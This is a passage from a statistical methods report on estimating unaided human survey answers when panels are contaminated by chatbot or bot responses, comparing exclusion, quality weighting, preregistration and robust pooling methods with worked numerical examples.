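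Kim proves that the estimate converges on the true θ if contaminated responses occupy few of the possible values, even if nobody knows which ones, provided the prior favours contamination at few values. Among the uncontaminated values, the relative frequencies still match those of engaged people. The true θ fits all of these frequencies and requires contamination only at the remaining few values. A wrong θ fits only a few values and requires contamination at almost all the others, which the prior makes unlikely. If contaminated responses spread over most of the values, the true θ loses this advantage.

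Kim's simulations agree with the theory. In the first, 500 people answered ten five-point items, which gives 41 possible total scores. Even when 40% of respondents chose the same option for every item, the 95% intervals contained the true mean close to 95% of the time. Random clicking, which spreads out the total scores, caused errors in every method Kim compared. The second simulation used counts from 0 to 20. Engaged respondents had a mean of 30% of the maximum, and 30% of the sample was contaminated. The intervals contained the true value 95% of the time when the contaminated mean was 75% of the maximum, but only 3% of the time when it was 45%. Changing the prior on ε did not fix the low coverage.

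Kim also applied ExHuber to a personality questionnaire completed by 394 crowdworkers. The 258 who passed both attention checks served as the reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, ExHuber moved the average for conscientiousness from 0.668 to 0.701, close to the reference of 0.710. But it moved the averages for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism slightly away from the reference. Careless respondents' scores overlapped with those of attentive respondents over most of each scale, so the method could not separate the two groups.

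Kim did not test LLM answers. LLM answers would roughly meet the condition if they all came from one chatbot that gives nearly the same reply every time. Westwood's agent did this on one scale but not on another. A panel whose respondents use several chatbots, or agents with varied personas, would probably fail the condition. An evaluator should plant AI responses and look at their distribution before assuming that the condition holds.

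ExHuber is of little use for single questions. A yes/no item has only two values, and an acceptance rate of 52% fits panel 4's answers perfectly with no contamination, so ExHuber would give 52% as the most likely human rate. On a seven-point item, Kim's proof applies only if at least six of the seven values are free of contamination, even with a one-parameter model of the human answers. ExHuber is better suited to long scales in panels with many straightliners or scripted bots.

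### Dropping whole panels

When screening leaves too much contamination, the evaluator can drop the worst panels. Ranking panels by their contaminated share, ε, is easier than estimating ε, because it doesn't require knowing the test's sensitivity or false-positive rate. As long as these rates are the same in every panel, a higher expected flag rate means a higher ε.

The table shows the results in the six-panel example if the evaluator drops panels one at a time, starting with panel 6, and takes the plain average of the rest. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error, and measures how far the estimate typically lies from the true 40%. The last column shows the RMSE if the evaluator first removes flagged respondents, using the test with 70% sensitivity and 3% false positives. All figures except the number of panels are percentages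 or percentage points.

| Panels kept | Mean | Bias | Standard error | RMSE | RMSE with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 49.8 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 47.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 44.7 | 4.7 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 41.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 40.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Without screening, keeping two panels is best. Dropping panel 2 as well would reduce the bias by 0.6 points, but the extra sampling error would outweigh that. With screening, panel 3 becomes clean enough to keep, and the RMSE falls to 1.5 points, lower than either step achieves alone. That figure depends on the test's false positives being unrelated to the answers.

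The best number of panels to keep depends on their size. Without screening, it would be three with 100 respondents in each, because sampling error matters more when panels are small, and one with 5,000 in each. Genuine differences between platforms are another reason to keep more panels. If unaided people's acceptance rates varied between panels with a standard deviation τ of 5 points, it would be better to keep three panels of 500 than two, because averaging over more platforms would reduce the influence of any one platform's population.

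A cut-off has drawbacks that the RMSE doesn't measure. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, object that a minimum standard for including studies draws an arbitrary line, may discard valuable evidence and leaves the bias in the included studies uncorrected. Panels 1 and 2, for example, still overstate acceptance by 1.4 points on average. Restriction is nevertheless common in medicine. According to training slides from Cochrane (2012), an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research, the main way to deal with risk of bias is to pool only the studies at lower risk or to report groups of studies separately.

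### Weighting panels by quality

An evaluator can give a suspect panel less weight instead of dropping it. *A quality-effects model for meta-analysis* (2008) introduced a method of this kind for clinical trials, and *Bias adjusted meta-analysis using the quality effects model* (Stone, Stern and colleagues, 2026) provides a software tutorial for it.

Doi, Barendregt and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in the meta-analysis of heterogeneous clinical trials II*, set out an updated version. The analyst scores each study's quality from 0 to 1 and divides every score by the highest one, which gives the relative quality *g*ⱼ. Study *j* then receives the weight

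*w*ⱼ = *g*ⱼ/*s*ⱼ² + *r*ⱼ

Here *s*ⱼ² is the sampling variance, as in inverse-variance pooling. The first term reduces the usual weight of every study except the best. The second term, *r*ⱼ, redistributes the removed weight, giving more of it to better studies. The model also widens the confidence interval when studies disagree.

For panels, 1 − ε is a natural quality score. In the six-panel example, it gives panel 6 a relative quality of 0.41. If the analyst redistributes the removed weight in proportion to quality, the pooled share falls from 49.9% under inverse-variance pooling to 47.5%, which removes only a quarter of the error. Steeper weights would remove more, but all six panels overestimate the share, and no weighted average can fall below the lowest panel estimate, 40.8%.

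Greenland and O'Rourke (2001) argue in *On the bias produced by quality scores in meta-analysis* that quality weights ignore the size and direction of each study's bias, so the weighted average is still biased. The weighting is worthwhile only if it reduces random error enough to compensate. Suppose two panels each have ε = 10% and therefore the same quality score. In one, the contaminated answers come from a chatbot that accepts the action 80% of the time, which causes an error of 4 points. In the other, they come from random clicks on a seven-point scale, where ratings from 5 to 7 count as acceptance, and the error is 0.3 points.

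When a score combines several indicators, the resulting ranking can depend on how they are weighted. Whiting, Harbord and Kleijnen (2005), in *No role for quality scores in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies*, applied five weighting schemes to the same checklist for 28 ultrasound studies, and the schemes ranked the studies differently, especially those of middling quality. A panel score that combines paste logs, failed perceptual tests and browser checks would have the same problem. A version of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers says that summary quality scores are "emphatically discouraged".

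Doi defends quality weights in *Evidence synthesis for medical decision making*, arguing that analysts cannot quantify bias with quality scores and don't need to if the scores only redistribute weight between studies. Doi and colleagues treat bias as an additional source of variance. In about a million simulated meta-analyses, their method had a smaller mean squared error than the random-effects model when studies differed, and it did no worse than that model when the quality scores were completely random.

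Those simulations don't settle whether to downweight contaminated panels. Estimates weighted by the true variances were unbiased, which means that the simulated biases averaged out around the true effect. In that case, downweighting the worst studies removes noise. But if most panels err toward the language model's answers, downweighting the worst ones removes only part of the shared error. Widening the confidence interval doesn't correct this error either. Nyaga and Arbyn (2024) point out in *Methods for meta-analysis and meta-regression of binomial data* that inflating the standard error for excess variation doesn't fix a statistical model that has overlooked important differences between studies.

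Two comparisons on real trials, both co-written by Doi, also suggest that the correction is modest. Stone, Glass and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of bias adjustment methods in meta-analysis*, compared the methods on two examples and concluded that the quality-effects model had fewer limitations than the others, though all gave similar adjustments. Stone, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of bias adjustment in meta-analysis using data-based and opinion-based methods*, reanalysed ten trials and found that the quality-effects model made only a minor adjustment.

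In the method of Turner and colleagues, experts estimate the likely size and direction of each study's biases, and the analyst shifts the study's result accordingly and widens its interval. In a reanalysis of a treatment for Rhesus-negative pregnant women, this moved the pooled effect by about 10% and almost tripled its variance. Evaluators are better placed than most medical reviewers to make this shift, because the contamination equation relates a panel's error directly to ε. Using ε only to set weights discards much of that information. Quality weights are reasonable when the panels' errors probably point in different directions, but they are a poor main defence against LLM answers.

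### Fixing the exclusions in advance

Every exclusion changes the baseline, so an evaluator who sees the results first can choose exclusions that give the answer they want, perhaps without realising it. Suppose a model accepts the action 52% of the time and counts as matching people if it is within 10 points of them. In the six-panel example, the model passes if the baseline is the average of three panels (42.3%) but fails if it is the average of two (41.4%), and an evaluator could defend either choice. Even with six clean panels of 500 people, keeping only the panel furthest from the model would overstate the gap by 2.8 points on average.

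Preregistration, which means publishing dated rules before collecting data, prevents this. The plan should name the indicators, because different checks flag different people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) applied two bot checks to the same 1,800 respondents in the United States. Prolific's authenticity check flagged none of them, while 15 had a reCAPTCHA score below 0.5. Deleting those 15 would change a 40% acceptance rate by half a point at most, but the choice of check could matter much more in a more contaminated panel.

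Thresholds should be numbers that do not depend on the main data. *From Delegation to Action Approval* initially set its minimum completion time at 12 minutes, half the median in a pilot. The survey firm's procedures in *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, were less transparent. The firm excluded 1,388 respondents using automated rules that adjusted during fieldwork and had no fixed benchmarks. One rule removed people who took less than a third of the median time. If fast bots are common, they lower the median, which lowers the threshold meant to catch them. Outsiders would also struggle to reproduce a rule that kept changing.

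For panels, the plan can fix the order of removal and a stopping rule. One workable rule is to drop panels in order of flag rate, highest first, and keep the number of panels that gives the smallest predicted RMSE. The predicted bias is the average estimated ε of the remaining panels multiplied by a guess at *m* − *h*, the difference between contaminated and human answers. The evaluator can base this guess on chatbots' answers and a small human pilot. In the six-panel example, the rule keeps two panels with a guess of 40 points and three with a guess of 10. Whoever applies the rule should work from a file that contains the flags but not the answers to the target items.

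The report should then give the number of exclusions and the estimate after every step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* lists its first 122 exclusions by reason, including 38 incomplete submissions, 43 duplicates and 27 failed attention checks. It also reports how later flags overlapped. Simpler diagnostics caught 33 responses, one LLM-based check flagged 14 of those 33 and no others, and a second LLM-based check added five new ones. Without such details, a reader might count one person with several flags as several suspects.

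*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows how to report results, as well as the number of respondents left, after each removal. The researchers first applied their preregistered exclusions, which left 165 people. They then removed respondents who gave the same answer to all 20 texts and those with low reCAPTCHA scores, which left 156, and repeated the main analyses after each removal. They could not update two hypothesis tests for the strictest sample because the de-identified data lacked the reCAPTCHA flags. Evaluators should therefore keep each respondent's flags in the data they analyse and share.

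For the six-panel example, a suitable report would give 49.8% for all respondents, 44.4% after removing flagged respondents and 40.7% after also dropping panels 4 to 6. If a new kind of agent appears during data collection, the evaluator may have to add an unplanned rule. The report should then show the baseline under both the original and the amended rules, and state whether anyone had seen the target answers before the change.

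## Outlier-robust pooling when only a few panels are bad

Flag rates are one way to decide which panels deserve less weight. Some pooling methods instead use how far each panel's result lies from the others, so they need no flags. These methods work well when most panels are nearly clean and one or two are badly contaminated, as could happen if an evaluator adds one unscreened MTurk panel to five panels with better controls.

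Suppose six panels of 500 respondents each have acceptance rates of 41%, 39%, 40%, 42%, 38% and 64%, and that 40% of unaided people accept the action on every platform. The first five panels are clean and differ only by sampling error, while contamination has raised the sixth by 24 points. The average of the six is 44% and the median is 40.5%. A random-effects model also gives 44.0%, but the sixth panel inflates its standard error to 4.1 points and the between-panel standard deviation τ to 9.8 points.

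### The weighted median and trimming

Hospital trials and survey panels differ in size, so a pooled median should weight them by precision. *The median and the mode as robust meta-analysis estimators* (Hartwig, Davey Smith and colleagues, 2020) defines a weighted median that does this. The analyst sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and weights each by its inverse variance, as a share of the total. A panel's position is the combined share of the panels below it plus half its own share. The weighted median is the value at position 50%, found by interpolating between the two nearest panels. In the example, the panel with an estimate of 40% is at position 41.8% and the panel with an estimate of 41% is at position 58.3%, so the weighted median is 40.5%.

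A single biased panel biases a weighted mean. The weighted median approaches the true value as panels accumulate, provided that biased panels hold less than half of the total weight, but with few panels it still shifts a little. When one of six panels lies far above the rest, the median falls between the third and fourth of the five good ones, which is about half a point too high on average here. Two such panels would raise it by about 1.5 points. The median is also less precise than the mean, with a standard error about 13% larger when all six panels are clean.

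Inverse-variance weights can undermine this protection when the estimates are shares. If the sixth panel's estimate were 95% instead of 64%, its sampling variance would be so small that the panel would get just over half the weight, and the weighted median would jump to 51%. Weighting panels by their number of respondents avoids this.

Trimming discards the panels that fit worst. Zheng, Barber and colleagues (2020), in *Trimmed Constrained Mixed Effects Models*, provide a program for it called LimeTr. The analyst decides in advance how many data points, *h*, to treat as sound. For whole panels, the program in effect chooses μ, τ and a weight *w*ⱼ between 0 and 1 for each panel to minimise

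Σ *w*ⱼ [ (*y*ⱼ − μ)² / (*s*ⱼ² + τ²) + ln(*s*ⱼ² + τ²) ], with Σ *w*ⱼ = *h*

Here *y*ⱼ is the panel's result and *s*ⱼ² is its sampling variance. The program selects panels while it estimates the mean, so a distant panel can't first distort the mean and then appear close to it. With *h* = 5, trimming removes the panel at 64% and gives an estimate of 40.0%. With *h* = 4, it also removes either the panel at 42% or the one at 38%, which are almost equally good candidates for removal, so the estimate is about 39.5% or 40.5%, respectively.

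In a simulation, Zheng and colleagues shifted 15 of 100 measurements far downward and set LimeTr to keep 80. It discarded all 15, along with about 6% of the sound measurements, and estimated a slope of 4.95 (the true value was 5). Three other packages estimated 0.03, though at least one was at a disadvantage because it is designed to detect outlying studies, not outlying measurements within studies. Trimming also understated the true spread between studies (4.9 instead of 6). It can likewise understate the spread between panels that really differ, because LimeTr removes the most distant ones whether or not anything is wrong with them.

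A trimmed panel may also contain accurate answers from a different population. Zheng and colleagues applied trimming to 14 results on vitamin A and diarrhoeal disease. Trimming reduced the estimated effect from −0.15 to −0.05 on a logarithmic scale and left almost no variation between studies, but the two trimmed studies covered older age groups than the others. An evaluator who trims a panel should check who was recruited for it before calling it contaminated.

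### Models with heavy tails

The standard random-effects model assumes that the panels' true values follow a normal distribution, which makes values far from the centre extremely unlikely. It can fit a panel with such a value only by moving the mean toward it and increasing τ. In *A new approach to outliers in meta-analysis*, Baker and Jackson (2008) proposed distributions with longer tails, which keep every study in the analysis but give outlying ones less weight. The usual choice is Student's *t* distribution, whose degrees of freedom, ν, control how long the tails are. Distant values are fairly common when ν is small, and the distribution approaches the normal as ν grows.

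Baker and Jackson's model applies the *t* distribution only to the true values, so it needs numerical integration. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution*, let each observed result follow a *t* distribution, which makes the calculation simple. Their model, tMeta, multiplies each panel's usual random-effects weight, 1/(*s*ⱼ² + τ²), by

*u*ⱼ = (ν + 1) / (ν + *d*ⱼ²), where *d*ⱼ² = (*y*ⱼ − μ)² / (*s*ⱼ² + τ²)

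The distance *d*ⱼ is how far panel *j* lies from the centre, in units of its expected spread. The fitting algorithm alternates between updating these factors and re-estimating μ, τ and ν until the values converge.

In the example, tMeta gives ν = 1.1, τ = 0 and a pooled share of 40.1%. The factor *u* is between 1.0 and 1.9 for the five clean panels but 0.017 for the sixth, which lies 11 standard errors from the centre. The sixth panel therefore gets about 0.2% of the total weight, compared with 17% in the random-effects model.

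A panel's pull on the mean is proportional to *u*ⱼ*d*ⱼ. This product grows until *d*ⱼ reaches √ν and then shrinks, so a moderately distant panel can distort the mean more than a very distant one. If 20% of the sixth panel's answers were contaminated and 80% of those accepted the action, the panel's share would be 48% and it would keep about 4% of the weight. The pooled share would be 40.4%, further from the truth than with the panel at 64%.

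A different model sorts the panels into two classes. Beath (2016), in *metaplus*, describes software for a mixture of two normal distributions with the same mean but different variances. If π is the share of outlying panels, the probability density of a panel's result is

(1 − π) × *N*(μ, *s*ⱼ² + τ₁²) + π × *N*(μ, *s*ⱼ² + τ₂²), with τ₂ > τ₁

where *N* is the normal density with the given mean and variance. An outlying panel still counts as evidence about μ, but as very imprecise evidence. An earlier model from Gumedze and Jackson (2011), in *A random effects variance shift model for detecting and accommodating outliers*, also gives suspect studies a larger variance. They prefer this to simply removing studies, and they recommend it as a companion to the standard random-effects model, not as a replacement.

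In the example, the mixture estimates are 19% for the proportion of outlying panels, 22 points for their standard deviation τ₂, and zero for τ₁. The pooled share is 40.0%. The table compares the methods with the sixth panel at 64% and at 48%.

| Method | Pooled share, sixth panel at 64% | Pooled share, sixth panel at 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance mean | 44.1% | 41.3% |
| Random-effects mean | 44.0% | 41.3% |
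| Weighted median | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Trimming with *h* = 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| tMeta | 40.1% | 40.4% |
| Two-component mixture | 40.0% | 40.3% |

All four robust methods come within half a percentage point of the true 40% in both cases. Trimming does best partly because we gave it the correct number of bad panels.

The models behave similarly on real data from ten trials of the drug CDP-choline for memory problems in older people, where one trial is an outlier. The normal model gives a pooled effect of 0.39, while tMeta and Beath's *t* distribution and mixture models all give 0.19. The confidence interval also narrowed, because the outlier had inflated the estimated variation between trials.

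Beath recommends the mixture when outliers are extreme, because the *t* distribution will fit them poorly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that the *t* models did better when they added an eleventh trial with an implausibly large effect of 60. The mixture's estimate rose to 5.9, the same as the normal model's, while both *t* models stayed near 0.2. But the mixture fitted the data exactly as well as the normal model, which suggests that the algorithm had missed a much better solution. An evaluator who uses a mixture should therefore refit it from several starting values. On a scale from 0% to 100%, no panel can produce an outlier as extreme as the added trial.

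### Diagnostics for single panels

The simplest diagnostic is to pool the panels repeatedly, leaving out a different one each time. Without the sixth panel, the average in the example falls to 40.0%. Without any one of the others, it stays between 44.4% and 45.2%. A statistic called DFBETAS expresses this change in standard errors, and a common rule is to flag any panel whose value exceeds 2/√*J*, where *J* is the number of panels. With six panels, the threshold is 0.82. The sixth panel is well above it, because it moves the random-effects mean by 4.0 points, about four times the standard error from the other five panels.

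A studentised deleted residual compares each panel with a prediction from the rest:

*r*ⱼ = (*y*ⱼ − μ₋ⱼ) / √(*s*ⱼ² + τ₋ⱼ² + SE₋ⱼ²)

The subscript −*j* marks estimates made without panel *j*, and SE is the standard error of the pooled mean. The sixth panel has a residual of 10.2, and no other panel's residual exceeds 1 in absolute value. Without the deletion, we would divide the sixth panel's distance from the overall average by the standard deviation of all six results and get only 2.0. With six panels this ratio can never exceed 2.04, however extreme one of them is, so a cut-off of 3 would flag nothing.

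Deleting one panel at a time fails if two distant panels hide each other, a problem called masking. If the panel at 38% had also come in at 64%, the residual of each distant panel would be only 1.6. The mixture model considers all panels at once and would still identify both. For each panel it gives a posterior probability of being an outlier:

*P*ⱼ = π*f*₂(*y*ⱼ) / [ (1 − π)*f*₁(*y*ⱼ) + π*f*₂(*y*ⱼ) ]

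where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the densities of the narrow and wide components. In the original example, this probability is almost 1 for the sixth panel and 2–3% for each of the others. With the sixth panel at 48%, it is still 96%, but the clean panels' probabilities rise to between 13% and 19%, because the two components now overlap.

tMeta has its own rule, which flags panels with an unusually small factor *u*. At the 5% level the threshold in the example is 0.018, so the sixth panel, at 0.017, barely qualifies even though it lies 11 standard errors from the centre. With only six panels, one extreme result is enough to make the model estimate very heavy tails, and under such tails extreme results are not very surprising.

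A panel flagged as an outlier may still be sound. In *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2026) say that no diagnostic can identify the true outliers, and they treat outlier diagnostics as sensitivity analysis. They applied four ways of handling outliers to 358 meta-analyses in behavioural science, each with two pooling methods. The typical change in the pooled effect was small, at most 0.047 standard deviations. Yet in 11.5% of the meta-analyses at least one combination reversed the statistical significance of the result, and in 15.9% at least one changed whether the effect reached the minimum size of interest. Nearly all of these reversals were in results already close to the boundary.

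The choice of pooling method can also change whether a model passes the 10-point test of matching people. In the example, a model that accepts the action 52% of the time passes with the random-effects mean, which is 8 points away, but fails with the robust estimates, which are 11.5 to 12 points away. The preregistered plan should therefore name the main pooling method, and the evaluator should report the results of the others beside it. Hartwig and colleagues recommend reporting the mean, the median and the mode when bias seems likely.

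### What simulations show, and the problem of few panels

The broadest comparison of these models gives them only modest support. In *Meta-analysis models relaxing the random effects normality assumption*, Panagiotopoulou, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024) reviewed 27 articles that proposed 24 alternatives to the normal distribution. They then tested 15 models, including four versions of the normal model, in 22 scenarios with 1,000 simulated meta-analyses each. The true effects followed a normal distribution, a skewed distribution or a mixture of two groups.

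The models' pooled means differed little in bias, but the models differed more in coverage, which is how often their 95% intervals contained the true value. When the true effects varied widely, all the models were substantially biased, and the *t* distribution and Beath's mixture tended to do worse than the rest. In most scenarios, the usual normal model did no worse than the others. The main gain came from flexible models that sort studies into clusters, which did best on several measures when the true effects formed two clearly separate groups.

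These results have limited bearing on contaminated panels because none of the scenarios contained a few isolated outliers in an otherwise uniform set, which is the situation the *t* distribution and Beath's mixture are designed for. The simulation also measured how well each model recovered the mean of all the true effects. In the two-group scenarios, 30% of the studies came from the smaller group, so a model that discounted them would count as biased, even though an evaluator with a contaminated minority would want it discounted. The study still shows that replacing the normal distribution helps little if the panels simply vary a lot.

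The smallest simulated meta-analyses contained 14 studies, and Panagiotopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models may not be useful with very few studies. Few evaluators will have ten panels, and Havranek and colleagues excluded meta-analyses with fewer than ten estimates because influence diagnostics are unreliable below that number.

Six panels can show that one result is far from the others, but they give very little information about the shape of the distribution. In the example, tMeta fits almost as well with ν fixed at 3 as with the estimated 1.1, and the choice changes the pooled share by less than 0.1 points. It matters more when the outlying panel is closer to the others. With the sixth panel at 48%, the two robust models fit better than the normal model, but not by enough to justify their extra parameters under the Akaike information criterion (AIC), one of the measures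 Beath suggests for choosing between models. An evaluator who followed AIC would report the random-effects mean of 41.3%, although the robust estimates are closer to the truth.

The evaluator also can't tell from six results whether a panel at 48% is contaminated or just more accepting, and so still needs the panel's flag rate. With fewer than about ten panels, it is sensible to fix ν in advance, for example at 3 or 4, and to show how the result changes with other values. The weighted median and leave-one-out estimates are also useful because they don't depend on estimating the shape of the tails.

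### A robust model for yes/no answers

The methods so far treat each panel's share as a normally distributed measurement with a known variance. This approximation is reasonable for 500 respondents and shares near 40%, but poor for small panels and shares close to 0% or 100%. If all 60 members of a panel accept the action, the formula *y*(1 − *y*)/*n* gives a variance of zero and therefore an infinite weight.

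Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre (2026), in *Addressing Outliers in Mixed-Effects Logistic Regression*, propose a robust logistic model that works with the counts instead, called the binomial-logit-*t* model. Applied to panels, it assumes that the number of acceptances in panel *j* follows a binomial distribution with probability *p*ⱼ, and that the log-odds of *p*ⱼ follow a *t* distribution with centre η, a scale and ν degrees of freedom. On the log-odds scale, a panel of 500 with 95% acceptance carries about a fifth as much information as one of the same size with 40% acceptance, whereas the inverse-variance formula for shares would give it five times as much weight.

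Burger and colleagues tested the model on monthly records of how regularly 392 patients took a cholesterol drug. It fitted better than three standard models and gave narrower intervals than the two that also allow for extra variation. The estimated averages were similar. In simulations with added outliers, the model had smaller errors than the version with normal tails.

The heavy tails must apply to the panels. In Burger and colleagues' model, the *t* distribution covers single monthly records, while differences between patients are normally distributed, so, as they note, the model is not robust to a patient whose whole record is unusual. An evaluator with one count per panel doesn't face this problem, but one who fits many questions at once, with a normal effect for each panel, would protect the baseline against an odd answer to one question and not against a panel that is contaminated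 throughout.

The evaluator also has to choose between reporting the median and the mean acceptance rate across panels. Converting η back to a share gives the median, which outliers barely affect. Computing the mean requires integrating over the whole *t* distribution, including the tail that represents the contaminated panels. The median is therefore the better choice for a baseline of unaided people.

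### What all these methods assume

By the contamination equation, panel *j* has an error of *b*ⱼ = εⱼ(*m*ⱼ − *h*), where *h* again stands for the mean answer of unaided people. The methods in this section recover *h* reliably under two conditions:

- Panels with *b*ⱼ close to zero hold more than half of the total weight.
- The errors in the remaining panels are either centred on zero, so that they roughly cancel, or large compared with √(*s*ⱼ² + τ²), so that the panels stand apart.

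Because *m*ⱼ − *h* varies by question, a heavily contaminated panel can be sound on one question and an outlier on another. The evaluator should therefore run the diagnostics separately for each question.

The methods depend on these conditions to different degrees. The weighted median can tolerate a biased majority if the errors fall on both sides of the truth. The mode, the other estimator that Hartwig and colleagues study, needs only that the unbiased panels form the largest group that agrees, though six panels are too few to locate it precisely. The *t* distribution and Beath's mixture are symmetric around μ, so they treat a panel that is 24 points too high the same as one that is 24 points too low. This symmetry does no harm when a single panel is far away, but it is a serious weakness when most panels lean moderately toward the model's answer, because the centre of the panels is then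 wrong. A mixture can represent such a lean only if its outlying component has a different mean.

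## Why symmetric robust estimators fail when most panels lean toward the model

In the six-panel example, every panel's acceptance rate is off in the model's direction, ranging from 40.8% to 64%, compared with 40% among unaided people. The methods that worked with one bad panel and five good ones do much worse here.

| Method | Pooled share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 49.8% | 9.8 points |
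| Random-effects mean | 49.8% | 9.8 points |
| Two-component mixture | 49.8% | 9.8 points |
| *t* distribution with ν fixed at 3 | 48.6% | 8.6 points |
| Average without the highest and lowest panels | 48.5% | 8.5 points |
| Median | 48.0% | 8.0 points |
| Trimming that keeps the best-fitting five panels | 47.0% | 7.0 points |

The median removes less than a fifth of the error. It lies halfway between panels 3 and 4, and panel 4 is 12 points too high. The six values are spread fairly evenly, so the heavy-tailed models have no outliers to downweight. If the analyst estimates ν from the data, the *t* model reduces to the normal model and also gives 49.8%. The mixture has a second solution, with a narrow group of panels around 42.8%, but its likelihood is slightly lower, so the software would discard it.

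Trimming harder, to the three panels that agree best, would improve the estimate here to 42.3%, because the three cleanest panels happen to give similar estimates. But an evaluator who saw only the answers would have no reason to keep exactly three panels, or to expect the ones that agree best to be the clean ones.

### More panels narrow the interval around the wrong value

The random-effects interval of about 42% to 57% excludes the true value of 40%. It uses normal quantiles, which are too narrow for only six panels. The Hartung–Knapp correction takes the standard error from the observed scatter and uses the *t* distribution. It widens the interval to 40.2–59.4%, which still narrowly excludes the true value. In real samples, noise would move the lower limit by about a point either way, so this nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about half the time.

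The interval is wide because τ includes the differences between the panels' errors as if they were ordinary variation between platforms. The average of those errors directly biases the pooled estimate.

Recruiting more panels makes this worse. Suppose an evaluator adds panels with the same mix of contaminated shares. The corrected interval narrows from 44.2%–55.4% with 12 panels to 46.2%–53.4% with 24 and 47.6%–52.0% with 60, but its centre stays at 49.8%. The median stays at 48%.

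The usual diagnostics give little warning. When the other five panels were clean, the panel at 64% was 10.2 standard errors from its prediction. In the six-panel example, a panel with the same 64% has a studentised deleted residual of only 2.3, because panels 4 and 5 lie between it and the rest and inflate the expected spread. A cut-off of 3 flags no panels. The DFBETAS rule flags only this panel, and narrowly (0.95 against a threshold of 0.82). Dropping it still leaves the average at 47.0%.

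### When the clean panels look like the outliers

Robust methods can do worse than the plain average when clean panels are a minority and their results differ clearly from the rest. Suppose two clean panels show 39% and 41%, while four panels with a contaminated share of 40% show 55%, 56%, 56% and 57%. The plain average is 50.7%, the median is 55.5%, and the two-component mixture gives 55.8%. The mixture separates the two groups correctly, but it gives each clean panel a probability of almost 1 of being an outlier because it treats the larger and tighter group as sound.

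A pattern like this has appeared in real polling data. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020) compared six online sources with at least 10,000 interviews each. Two were panels recruited by post from random samples of home addresses, and about 1% of their respondents were bogus. In the other four, which people could join themselves, 4% to 7% were bogus. The share of respondents who said the country was heading in the right direction was 30% and 31% in the two address-recruited panels, compared with 37% to 39% in the other four sources.

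The median of these six figures is 37%. Trimming to four sources gives 37.8% and discards the two with the fewest bogus respondents. But bogus answers explain only part of the gap. When the researchers removed them, the four opt-in figures fell by two to four points, to between 33% and 37%, and the address-recruited figures did not change. The rest of the gap may reflect undetected bogus respondents or, since the figures are unweighted, real differences between the samples. Nobody knows the true share, but the two panels that a robust method would reject probably give a better estimate.

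How often an evaluator faces this problem depends on where the panels come from. Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT assistance in only about 1% of Prolific submissions. Even if the model's answer replaced the person's in all of those submissions, a model acceptance rate of 80% would raise a human rate of 40% by only 0.4 points. In a pool of such panels, the choice between mean and median hardly matters. The risk is greatest when most of the pool comes from marketplaces or unscreened MTurk.

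### The error that no symmetric method can remove

Having more than six panels would not prevent these failures. Suppose that in Huber's contamination model, clean observations are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and ε is 25%. Two clean distributions with means 0.86 apart can then produce the same observed distribution, because contamination can fill in the parts where the two bell curves do not overlap. No estimator can distinguish the two cases, so it must be off by at least 0.43 in one of them, however large the sample. The median's worst error in a large sample is also 0.43, so no other method can have a smaller worst-case error in this setting.

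Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives the general result. With *n* observations, the median's error is at most of order

1/√*n* + ε

Only the first term shrinks as data accumulate. Kamath calls the second the cost of contamination.

*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* illustrates the second term with simulations in which a fifth of the observations lie far above all the others. The median's bias was 0.315 standard deviations with 25 observations and 0.318 with 400. Huber's estimator, a compromise between the mean and the median, had a bias of 0.41. This rose to about 0.5 when the spread of the clean data had to be estimated, because contamination inflates that estimate and makes distant values look less unusual. An inflated τ has the same effect on panels.

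Estimators that ignore distant values altogether did better, but only when there was a clear gap between the clean and contaminated values. With a known spread and 100 observations, Tukey's estimator, one of these, had a bias of 0.001 when the contaminated values began three standard deviations beyond the largest clean value, and 0.305 when they began one standard deviation beyond it. Least trimmed squares, which keeps the best-fitting subset, had almost no bias in either case, but it relies on most observations being clean and on every contaminated value lying outside the range of the clean ones.

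For pooled panels, an "observation" in these results can be a single answer or a whole panel's estimate. If a quarter of the panels are bad and the rest are completely clean, with standard errors of 2.2 points, the median of many panels is off by at most about one point, which is why robust pooling works so well against a few bad panels. In the six-panel example, however, every panel is at least slightly contaminated, so ε is 100% when each panel counts as one observation, and the guarantee no longer applies.

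An evaluator who knows each panel's contaminated share can do better without knowing the direction of the errors. For answers on a bounded scale, *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* proves that the smallest achievable squared error is of the order of the minimum, over all thresholds *t*, of

1/*N*(*t*) + *t*²

where *N*(*t*) is the number of responses whose probability of contamination is at most *t*. An estimator that averages those responses and ignores the rest achieves this rate. In the six-panel example, the minimum is at *t* = 2%, so the evaluator would use panel 1 alone. A smoother version of the method gives panel 1 about 97% of the weight and panel 2 the other 3%, for a pooled share of 40.8%.

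This defends against the worst case, in which contaminated answers could be all acceptances or all refusals. It effectively discards most of the data and depends on having a nearly clean panel to keep. If at least half of the responses in every panel were contaminated, estimation would generally be impossible without further assumptions.

### What knowing the direction makes possible

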